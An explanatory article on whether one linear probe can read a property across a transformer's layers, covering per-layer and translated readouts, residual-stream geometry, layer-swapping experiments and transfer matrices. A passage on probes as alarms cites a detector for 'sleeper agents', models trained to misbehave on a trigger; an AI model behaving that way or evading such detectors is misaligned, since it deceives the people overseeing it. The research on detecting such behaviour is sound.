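# Whether one probe format can capture representations across a network's layers

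## Layers, probes and three ways to read them

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. Because the list has a fixed length, it is also a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, every layer holds one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the text. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Even this small network holds 576 numbers per token at every layer.

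Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, and the information the network has to track, such as which digits are already in a row of the puzzle, ends up spread over many of them. A probe, one of the oldest and least computationally demanding tools for finding this information, is a small classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a property of the input or of the computation. Anyone who wants to follow a property through a whole network must decide whether to use one probe at every depth, a separate probe for each layer, or something in between. The choice depends on whether the information keeps the same form from layer to layer, and many methods are built on the assumption that it does.

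### The linear probe

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum and a threshold. For a yes-or-no property it computes

P(property | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a vector with one weight per entry of h, and b is a single number called the bias. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. It passes 0.5 exactly where w·h + b = 0, so b fixes the threshold. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. For a property that comes as a number, researchers leave out the sigmoid and fit an ordinary linear regression.

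To train a probe, one runs labelled inputs through the network without changing it, records the activations at a chosen layer (and, in a transformer, a chosen token), and adjusts w and b so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. One then judges the probe by its score on inputs held back from the fitting. Kniazev and Fijalkow used 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing. At each layer they fitted 243 probes, one for every pairing of a digit with a row, column or box, to predict whether the digit was already there.

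Accuracy is the share of test examples that land on the correct side of the threshold. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe can therefore have low accuracy and a perfect AUC. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes at the point where the puzzle's clues end and then applied them, unchanged, to later points in the solution. The share of cases in which the probes got a digit's status right in every row, column and box fell towards zero, but in the middle layers the AUC stayed at 1.0 throughout. As the grid fills up, almost every digit is present almost everywhere, so the threshold b, set on a sparse board, falls in the wrong place even though the direction w still ranks the examples correctly. A probe moved from one layer to another can fail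 in the same way, and accuracy alone will not show whether the direction or the threshold is wrong.

### One probe per layer

Researchers had already trained classifiers on word vectors in 2015, according to Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The practice of placing linear probes throughout a deep network goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and made sure the probes did not influence the network. Each layer's probe had its own weights and bias.

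On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes predicted which object was in a picture. Their error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 77% about halfway up and 31% after the last, and it rarely rose from one block to the next. Alain and Bengio pooled the activations over the positions in the image, but the early blocks still gave 256 numbers and the last ones 2,048, so no single probe could have weights of the right length for all of these layers.

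The probe's error falls with depth even though no layer can hold more information about the picture than the one before it, since each layer works only from the previous layer's output. (In a transformer, this limit applies to a layer as a whole. The vector at a single token can gain information from other tokens.) Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. Similarly, the error falls because deeper layers arrange the information in a way that a linear probe can use more easily.

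### Format

The format of a property at a layer is the way the layer's activations encode it, which determines how a readout must recover it. Suppose a toy network's activations have two entries. At layer 1, the first entry is +1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is +1 if the statement is in French and −1 if it is not. At layer 2, the entries are swapped. A linear probe with weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = 0 classifies every statement's truth correctly at layer 1. At layer 2, the same probe detects French instead, so if language and truth are unrelated, it predicts truth no better than chance. A new probe trained at layer 2 would learn w = (0, 1) and be perfect again, because that layer also encodes truth linearly, though in a different format.

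Layer 3 in the example stores truth in the first entry again, but as 5 for true and 3 for false instead of +1 and −1. The layer 1 probe still ranks every true statement above every false one, for an AUC of 1, but it labels every statement true. At layer 4, the two entries have the same sign for true statements and opposite signs for false ones. No weighted sum of the entries achieves an AUC above 0.5, although comparing their signs separates true statements from false ones. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the information is still there.

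Real networks do something like the swap between layers 1 and 2. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a preference score for each task, and trained probes to predict that score. The correlation between predicted and true scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2 and peaked at a little over 0.8 around layer 30, so preference is linearly readable almost from the first layer. But the weight vectors from early layers are nearly at right angles to those from late layers, and an early probe predicts poorly when applied to late activations. The direction is stable only from about layer 26 onward.

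### Three readouts and what each assumes

There are three ways to read one property at several layers. In the formulas, a subscript ℓ marks anything that may differ from layer to layer.

| Readout | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readout | σ(w·h_ℓ + b) | The same direction and the same threshold at every layer |
| Translated readout | σ(w·(M_ℓh_ℓ + c_ℓ) + b) | The same content at every layer, up to a linear map (with a shift) |
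| Per-layer probe | σ(w_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ) | A linear encoding at every layer, and nothing more |

A fixed readout requires activations of the same length at every layer, which a transformer has. The layers may also use similar coordinates, because each adds its output to the same running sum, the residual stream. The translated readout first uses a matrix M_ℓ and a shift c_ℓ to map each layer's activations into common coordinates, then applies one shared probe. Some of the "lenses" that read intermediate layers through a language model's own output vocabulary work this way.

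*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers translating a probe f from activations h to a second set of activations h′ = g(h), where g is an invertible linear map plus a shift. The translated probe f′ = f∘g⁻¹ undoes the map and then applies f, so every input keeps its original score. If f is linear, so is f′: for g(h) = Ah + t, the new weights are (A⁻¹)ᵀw and the new bias is b − w·A⁻¹t. Such a change of coordinates therefore doesn't harm a per-layer probe, since training will find the new weights, but it can make a fixed readout fail. Lee and Kondor also prove that, under mild conditions, the final layers of two models with identical outputs must be related by such a map. Their theorem does not cover two layers of the same model. A layer is non-linear and may discard information or add new information, so experiments must test whether a linear map connects its input to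 its output well enough.

For a single property, the translated readout is equivalent to a per-layer probe, because w·(M_ℓh_ℓ + c_ℓ) + b is a weighted sum of h_ℓ plus a constant. If someone fits M_ℓ using labels for that property, success shows only that the property is linearly readable at that layer. Success is evidence of translation only if the maps are fitted without those labels, for instance by matching unlabelled activations between layers, and the shared probe then works at layers on which it wasn't trained.

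The three assumptions are nested. If a fixed readout works, so does a translated one (with an M_ℓ that changes nothing), and if a translated one works, so does a per-layer probe. The reverse doesn't hold. High accuracy from per-layer probes at every depth may show that a network "represents" something throughout, as is often claimed, but it isn't evidence that the layers share a format. In the toy network, for example, the probes at layers 1 and 2 were perfect but had no weights in common.

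Gemma's preference direction is not unusual in changing across layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked 17 concepts in 29 language models, defining each concept's direction as the difference between the average activations with and without it. He compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape averaged 0.285. Estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to activations to change behaviour. In four other measurements across layers, one per model, the cosine between versions of a steering direction falls from about 0.5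 when they are two layers apart to nearly the level of random vectors when they are eight apart. One direction, built from personas with different appetites for risk, was an exception and kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 across 14 to 16 layers.

These figures are evidence against a fixed readout, but they don't settle the question. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so a cosine of 0.285 indicates real overlap, perhaps enough to tell positive from negative examples. The direct test is to train the probe at one layer and score it at the others.

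### What a good score leaves open

A probe with enough parameters can learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its score on the real task is much weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

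Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). The first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is present. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same concern about probes for grammatical categories in general. Belinkov notes that random tags suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear what to randomise for whole sentences. The control has to match the likely shortcut, which in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) was an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. The control there shuffled labels among activations at the same position, and the real probes still scored 0.26 to 0.28 higher in AUC on average.

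Even a selective probe shows only that a property is decodable. Testing whether the network uses that property takes an intervention, in which researchers change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. Amnesic probing deletes the component along w, while activation patching replaces it with the component from a different input. Kniazev and Fijalkow patched their Sudoku directions to signal that a digit was already in the row, column and box of the square where it belonged, and the model's preferred move changed in 99% of cases. A null result from deletion is harder to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

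Other probes have done less well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a learned dictionary of features to break a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into components. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's answer flipped 13 to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a clearer separation between the probe's score and the model's output for toxicity in the smaller Gemma-2-2B. They could cut the score by more than half without ever changing the model's next word, and they could also change that word every time while barely affecting the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness.

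How much a model uses what a probe reads also varies with depth. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference probe predicts best at layer 32, but adding its direction to the activations changes the model's choices mainly between layers 17 and 26. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues found an even higher correlation, 0.946, but almost no effect on choices, though they tried only ten pairs of tasks.

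How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. A probe used as an alarm works if the information can be decoded, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues cite a linear detector by MacDiarmid and colleagues for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector reached an AUC above 0.99, without any evidence that the models used the direction it read.

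## What in a transformer favours a shared format

A fixed readout makes sense only if the coordinates at one layer are related to those at the next, and in many neural networks they aren't. Convolutional image networks such as ResNet-50 usually can't use one readout across all layers because their layers differ in width.

In a plain multilayer network, each layer multiplies the previous activation by a weight matrix and applies the same simple non-linear function to every entry. If all the layers have the same width, one fixed probe can be applied to each of them, but the architecture gives no reason to expect it to work. Reordering the entries of layer 2, along with the rows of the matrix that produces them and the columns of the matrix that receives them, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A probe from layer 1 would then apply its weights to different entries of layer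 2. Each layer can be reordered separately in this way, so nothing in training favours lining up the fifth entry of layer 2 with the fifth entry of layer 1. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025) also note in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that nothing in a plain network encourages its layers to share a representation, whereas a transformer's residual connections might.

### The running sum

A transformer layer adds to its input instead of replacing it:

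h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here f_ℓ stands for everything the layer computes. That includes attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Applying a probe's weights to both sides gives

w·h_{ℓ+1} = w·h_ℓ + w·f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

So each layer changes the probe's score only by what it adds along w. If layer 5 adds a truth value along w and no later layer adds anything in that direction, a probe trained just after layer 5 will give the same scores fifty layers later. The value persists until a later layer cancels it. In a network without residual connections, the first term on the right is missing, so each layer has to recreate whatever it passes on.

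High dimension also helps. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a layer that computes something unrelated will barely change the probe's score.

A residual layer can still swap two entries, as layer 2 of the toy network did, but the swap requires a large update. To turn (1, −1) into (−1, 1), the layer has to add (−2, 2), which is twice as long as the activation. Updates of that relative size are rare in large language models. *Deja Vu* (2023) compared activations at consecutive layers of the 96-layer OPT-175B and found a cosine similarity of around 0.99 from the second layer on. The similarity is this high because the running sum is much longer than what each block adds to it.

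This is weaker support for a fixed readout than it seems, because small turns add up. If every update is at right angles to the current activation, the cosines multiply, and a cosine of 0.99 between adjacent layers leaves only about 0.4 between the second layer of OPT-175B and the last. The assumption is realistic. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports updates at approximately right angles in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. Also, any one property is a small part of an activation, so its direction can turn a long way while the whole activation hardly turns.

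### Why the sum is no guarantee

Researchers often call the residual stream "linear" and take this as a reason to trust methods that read or edit it. Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes this inference. Adding a vector v to the activation at some layer does not simply add v to every later activation, because each later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly, through its MLP, its normalisation and its attention to other tokens. The residual stream is a weighted sum of layer outputs, but Hewitt points out that the same is true of an activation in a network without residual connections, with a weight of 1 on the latest output and 0 on all the others. He concludes that trust in such methods has to be based on their results.

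His argument shows that the architecture alone can't predict the effect of an edit. For reading, though, it does matter whether the weight is 1 or 0, because a weight of 1 keeps the old value in the probe's score. The equation doesn't restrict the other term, so layer 7 might detect the truth value along w, write its negative along w to cancel it, and write a fresh copy along some other direction u. The network would still carry the truth value, but the probe would stop working. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suspect that the last layers do some of this kind of removal, clearing out features that are no longer needed and would add noise to the prediction.

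The sum also gets longer. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) fed GPT-2 sequences of random tokens and found that the average activation was 11 times as long after the first layer as before it, and 110 times as long at the end. The cosine between the initial activation and any later one was close to 0. Each block, meanwhile, normalises its input before using it, typically with RMSNorm:

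N(h) = h / √(‖h‖²/d)

Real implementations of normalisation also add a tiny constant under the root and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. If GPT-2 wrote a component at layer 1 and no later layer changed it, the component would be only about a tenth as large after normalisation at the final layer as at layer 1. For a probe on raw activations, the component stays the same size, but the variation from everything else may have grown. For a probe on normalised activations, the scores shrink, so the threshold can fail even where the ranking is preserved.

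Growth has a second effect, which favours a fixed readout. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) argues that later layers should change the stream's direction less than earlier ones, because an update of a given size turns a longer vector less. It also notes that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages this growth, and that the contributions of the last few layers rise again. A shared format should therefore be most likely after the early layers and before the last few. Gemma's preference direction settles only around layer 26, which fits the expectation about early layers.

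Lombardo and colleagues looked for the same kind of movement in the information that predicts the next token. At each layer they trained a linear map that corrects the activation so that the model's output matrix can decode it, then compared the directions on which neighbouring layers' maps acted most strongly. The overlap rose over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. So additive updates do not keep the readout fixed, although it changes more slowly in the middle layers. The method tracks where the maps make their largest corrections, so it misses information that the output matrix can already decode without correction.

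### Models that change the sum

The simple update no longer describes every leading model. Kimi (2026) built its 2.8-trillion-parameter open model K3 on Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum with a weighted average. In the formula that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, the input to layer ℓ is

a_ℓ = α_{ℓ,0}v_0 + α_{ℓ,1}v_1 + … + α_{ℓ,ℓ−1}v_{ℓ−1}

where v_0 is the token's embedding (its starting vector), v_i is the output of layer i, and the weights α sum to 1. The model computes the weights afresh for each layer and each input. A truth value from layer 5 might therefore count heavily at layer 20, hardly at all at layer 21 and heavily again at layer 22. A fixed probe on the layers' inputs would lose the signal and regain it without any layer having cancelled anything.

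*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several parallel streams and mix them at every layer, using a matrix of non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't carry over directly to such models. Part of the argument for single-stream models still applies. Because the columns sum to 1, mixing leaves the total of the streams unchanged, so a value written along w stays in that total until a layer cancels it. This doesn't hold for a probe on one stream alone, because mixing can change how much of the value that stream contains.

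### One rotation for the whole stream

The residual stream of a transformer is often said to have "no privileged basis", which seems to count against any shared coordinates. A basis is the set of axes along which an activation's numbers are measured. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that the phrase means there is no reason to expect individual coordinates to have any particular meaning.

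The argument goes as follows. Choose a rotation matrix Q and replace every activation h by Qh. To compensate, change each matrix W that writes to the stream into QW, and each matrix W that reads from it into WQᵀ. Rotation preserves length, so N(Qh) = QN(h), and a reading matrix now computes

WQᵀ · QN(h) = WN(h)

which is what it computed before. The model gives the same output for every input, yet every direction w in the stream has become Qw. *SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem and uses it to compress models.

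According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the invariance holds only once the learned gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices, and it breaks if the model also normalises a block's output, with gains, before adding it to the stream. LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, allows only rotations that preserve the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but SliceGPT can convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm.

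A probe therefore has to look for directions rather than single coordinates, and there is no reason to expect a probe from one model to work on a separately trained copy. Within one model, the argument if anything favours related coordinates across layers, because the rotation has to be the same everywhere. *ARO* (2026) states that the embeddings, all the layers and the output head must share it. SliceGPT rotates layers differently, so it has to insert an extra matrix, Q_{ℓ−1}ᵀQ_ℓ, into the path that normally carries the sum forward unchanged. In a plain network, by contrast, each layer can be rearranged on its own.

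Shared coordinates are still not a shared format, since two layers can write the same property along different directions.

In practice, trained models favour some coordinates. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues later found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, should be about 3 if the axes are arbitrary. In the trained model it was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

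Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all axes alike left the outliers in place. Rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss, which ruled out rounding errors in the arithmetic. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the outliers vanished from the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates inside the layers, but when every read and write had a different rotation, they almost disappeared there too. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the existing axes as special. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) has since added supporting evidence,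 as the outliers almost disappeared when its optimiser did Adam's averaging in a rotated basis.

Outliers can inflate the measured similarity between layers. If the same few coordinates are huge at two layers, the cosine between the two activations will be high even if the remaining thousand coordinates differ, and those may well encode the property of interest.

### Similar geometry at different depths

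*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad comparison of transformers with convolutional networks on this point. It compared two ResNets with four vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. For every pair of layers, the study computed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how well the similarities between inputs at one layer match those at the other.

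Early and late layers were highly similar in the vision transformers but much less so in the ResNets, whose layers fell into distinct stages. To find out whether the running sum was responsible, Raghu and colleagues trained vision transformers with the skip connections (the paths that carry the sum forward) removed from a single block. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it. Removing the connections from a middle block lowered accuracy by only 4%, so the models could do nearly as well without a uniform geometry.

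ResNets also have skip connections, so adding each block's output to a running sum is not enough to produce a shared format. Raghu and colleagues found that, relative to what the blocks added, skip connections carried much more of the activation in vision transformers than in ResNets.

However, CKA can't show that a fixed probe will transfer, because it ignores rotations and uniform rescaling. In the toy network, layer 2 has the same entries as layer 1 but in swapped positions. The two layers have a CKA of exactly 1, yet the truth probe from layer 1 performs at chance on layer 2. High CKA is better evidence for a translated readout, since such a readout can include a rotation.

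Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared layers more finely in 24 open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model, recorded the last token's activation after every layer, and listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at each layer by cosine similarity. They counted two layers as similar if their lists overlapped.

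A text's neighbours changed with depth inside a model but matched between models at similar relative depth. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. The pattern held for every pair of models, with a p-value of at most 0.005 in a test that allowed for dependence between nearby layers. The later layers resembled one another more than the other layers did.

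Different companies trained these models separately, so the agreement suggests that the change with depth is part of how language models process text, not an accident of one training run. The change also means that rotating and rescaling activations can't turn Llama's layer 10 into its layer 30, because those operations preserve nearest neighbours, although a more general linear map might.

A fixed probe can still work when the nearest neighbours change, because neighbours depend on whatever dominates the activation, and the probe may be reading a much weaker feature. In the toy network's layer 1, the first entry holds truth and the second holds language. If we stretch the language entry to ±10, the nearest statements of a different type are those in the same language. If we stretch the truth entry instead, they are those with the same truth value. The probe (1, 0) is perfect in both cases,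 even though the neighbours have changed completely.

### Skipping and reordering layers

A more direct approach is to give a layer input from the wrong depth and see whether the network still works. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) did this with residual convolutional networks and found that error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted or shuffled. Sun and colleagues ran a larger set of such tests on two transformers, Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). They did not change the weights, except for some fine-tuning that is part of BERT's standard evaluation. They tested Llama on five benchmarks, ranging from word prediction to school mathematics, and scaled the scores so that 0 matched guessing and 1 matched the full model's performance.

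Skipping a single layer, or switching it with its neighbour, did little harm in the middle of Llama2-7B and a great deal among the first and last few layers. They then altered whole spans of middle layers:

| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline, milder than skipping |
| Run them in random order (average of ten orders) | Milder than reversing |
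| Run them side by side on the same input and average the results | Milder than skipping, but worse than reversing |
| Replace each with a copy of the central layer | Rapid collapse to guessing |

Nearly all of these changes hurt mathematics and abstract reasoning most. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it, and that the layers at either end use their own spaces. Cosine similarities between activations gave similar groups. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, these were the first layer, the next three, the middle layers, and the last one or two. Reading activations through the output vocabulary with the Jacobian lens divides models into three bands. The appendix of *Transformer Layers as Painters* reports that Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama, while Pythia-6.9B tolerated the changes less well, especially reordering.

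Lad and colleagues found much the same in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours preserved 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, but doing so at the first layer was catastrophic. They offer redundancy as a different explanation. Residual connections may let a network form many partly independent paths, so losing one has little effect. The small updates in OPT-175B suggest another explanation, that removing a layer that adds little to the sum barely changes the next layer's input. Neither explanation requires a property to keep the same direction over many layers.

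Sun and colleagues' reordering results are stronger evidence of a shared format. A displaced layer is like a transferred readout, because its weights were fitted at one depth and are now applied to activations from another. Running the middle layers in reverse worked better than leaving them out, so the displaced layers were not just producing harmless noise. The middle layers of Llama2-7B must therefore share much of their format. But a layer uses many directions at once, and a benchmark score averages over all of them, so individual directions, such as those for deception or task preference, could still rotate between layers.

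Similarity in one test also does not reliably carry over to another. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) used several criteria to choose a layer of Qwen3-8B to delete. Deleting the layer that CKA marked as most redundant raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by swapping layers and measuring the change in output.

In *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2025) studied TabPFN v1, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, transformers that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the label of a new row. On 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, they swapped, skipped and repeated layers. They also trained a linear probe for the label at each layer of the same networks and measured its AUC at the other layers.

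The probes tended to work at layers later than the one they were trained on, but not at earlier ones. The running sum would produce this asymmetry, since what an early layer writes can persist, while a late probe may depend on something the early layers haven't written yet. The pattern was clearest in TabPFN v2, appeared only in the early layers of TabPFN v1, and was weakest in TabICL. Yet swapping middle layers in TabPFN v2 seriously harmed its performance. Repeating a layer ruined Llama's performance but was mostly harmless in the tabular models and sometimes helped. Balef and colleagues used one data split and one trained copy of each model, so the details may not hold up, but one network in which probes transfer and layers can't be swapped is enough to show that a swap test cannot replace a probe test.

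## Testing whether a probe trained at one layer works at another

A transfer matrix is a square table of scores made by training a probe at each layer and testing it, unchanged, at all the others. The method comes from neuroscience, where it is used with moments in time instead of layers. King and Dehaene (2014) described it as "temporal generalisation" in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*.

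### Filling in the matrix

For a transformer, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run a set of labelled inputs through the network and save the activation at every layer, always at the same token position.
2. Split the inputs into a training set and a test set, and use the same split at every layer.
3. Train one probe per layer on the training inputs.
4. Score every probe on the test inputs at every layer, without refitting anything.
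5. Write the score of layer i's probe on layer j's activations in row i, column j.

The diagonal of the matrix, where i equals j, contains the ordinary per-layer scores. Every other cell shows how well a probe trained at one layer works at another without retraining. The full matrix takes little more compute than the diagonal alone, because each input still passes through the network once and each probe is still trained once.

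The training and test sets must be split by input rather than by individual activation. An input's activations at neighbouring layers are nearly identical, so if a sentence is in the training set at layer 10 and in the test set at layer 11, a probe that has memorised the sentence will seem to transfer. Closely related inputs cause the same problem. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, trained classifiers to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at something animate. They recommend holding out every recording for a given picture, such as a picture of a car, because a classifier trained on some of those recordings may learn to recognise the picture rather than whether it shows something animate. Similarly, sentences built from the same template or around the same noun should all go in the training set or all go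 in the test set.

Step 4 also covers standardisation. Many researchers subtract the mean μ of each entry and divide by its standard deviation s before fitting a probe. Both numbers then belong to the probe, because

w·((h − μ)/s) + b = (w/s)·h + b − (w/s)·μ

where the divisions are entry by entry. Recomputing μ and s at the test layer changes the weights and the threshold, which makes the readout a translated one.

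The toy network shows what a finished matrix looks like. Suppose half the statements are true, half are in French, the two are unrelated, and layer 3 keeps language in the second entry. Each cell gives the AUC, with accuracy in brackets:

| Probe trained at | Tested at layer 1 | Tested at layer 2 | Tested at layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.0 (100%) | 0.5 (50%) | 1.0 (50%) |
| Layer 2 | 0.5 (50%) | 1.0 (100%) | 0.5 (50%) |
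| Layer 3 | 1.0 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) | 1.0 (100%) |

Layers 1 and 3 use the same direction and differ only in the threshold. AUC shows this, but by accuracy all three layers appear unrelated. King and Dehaene prefer AUC because a transferred classifier may put every example in the same category. Accuracy is still worth reporting, because anyone who plans to use one probe with one threshold needs both the direction and the threshold to transfer.

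### A ceiling and a floor

An off-diagonal score is hard to interpret without the score of the target layer's own probe, which is the diagonal cell in the same column. If a transferred probe has an AUC of 0.60 and the layer's own probe has 0.62, the transfer lost almost nothing, and a linear probe can read little from that layer. If the layer's own probe instead has 0.99, the layer holds the information in a different format. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also uses the target's own probe as the ceiling when it transfers probes between models, and it keeps the original standardisation unchanged.

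The ceiling isn't strict, because a probe trained where the property stands out clearly can find a better direction than one trained on noisier activations. In King and Dehaene's simulations, a signal that grew over time while keeping its format still produced an asymmetric matrix, because classifiers trained on the strong signal did better on the weak signal than classifiers trained on the weak signal did on the strong one. An asymmetric matrix therefore doesn't prove that the format changed. But in the tabular models that Balef and colleagues studied, probes transferred to later layers and not to earlier ones. If the signal in those models grows with depth, noise would have produced the opposite pattern.

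To estimate the floor, one shuffles the labels, retrains all the probes and refills the matrix, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting scores shows the range expected by chance for this data set, which matters most when one class is much larger than the other. For a model with 32 layers, the matrix has 1,024 cells, so about 51 would pass a 5% significance test by chance alone. To address this, Grootswagers and colleagues describe testing whether clusters of neighbouring points are above chance.

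None of these controls can show that the probe detects the intended property. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple factual statements, and the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 on. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers didn't have this problem. A transfer matrix built only from statements without "not" would have had excellent scores at layer 4, even though the probes there weren't detecting truth. The test inputs should therefore include cases where the intended property and the features likely to be mistaken for it would give different labels.

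### Reading the patterns

| Pattern in the matrix | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A square block of high scores | The format is stable across those layers |
| A narrow band along the diagonal | The format keeps changing |
| Several separate blocks | The network works in stages, each with its own format |
| A high patch away from the diagonal | An earlier format returns |
| A patch well below chance | The direction has reversed |

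A probe whose ranking is reversed at another layer is easy to mistake for one that fails there. If its AUC is 0, it ranks every negative example above every positive one, so flipping its sign makes it perfect. Flipping the sign doesn't help a probe with an AUC of 0.5, because the AUC stays at 0.5.

King and Dehaene simulated brain signals with several of these structures. A stable code, a chain of different codes and a code that came back later all had the same diagonal and differed only in the cells off the diagonal. Testing each probe only at the layer where it was trained gives just the diagonal, so it can't distinguish these structures either.

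Both main patterns appear in brain responses. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that either matched or didn't. Classifiers could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last sound, but each worked only briefly, which gave a diagonal. The later response to a rare five-sound sequence gave a square.

Speech production looks like a chain as well. Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches*, analysed recordings from four small electrode arrays in the cortex of each of two people with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, who had tried to speak some 20,000 sentences. The matrices for phonemes, syllables and words were all diagonal. On average, the activity pattern stayed valid for 1.03 seconds for a phoneme, 1.64 for a syllable and 2.45 for a word. A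 decoder trained one second before a phoneme began failed one second after, although the brain was still representing the phoneme. Gadonneix and colleagues suggest that the changing code lets the same few neurons hold several successive phonemes without mixing them up.

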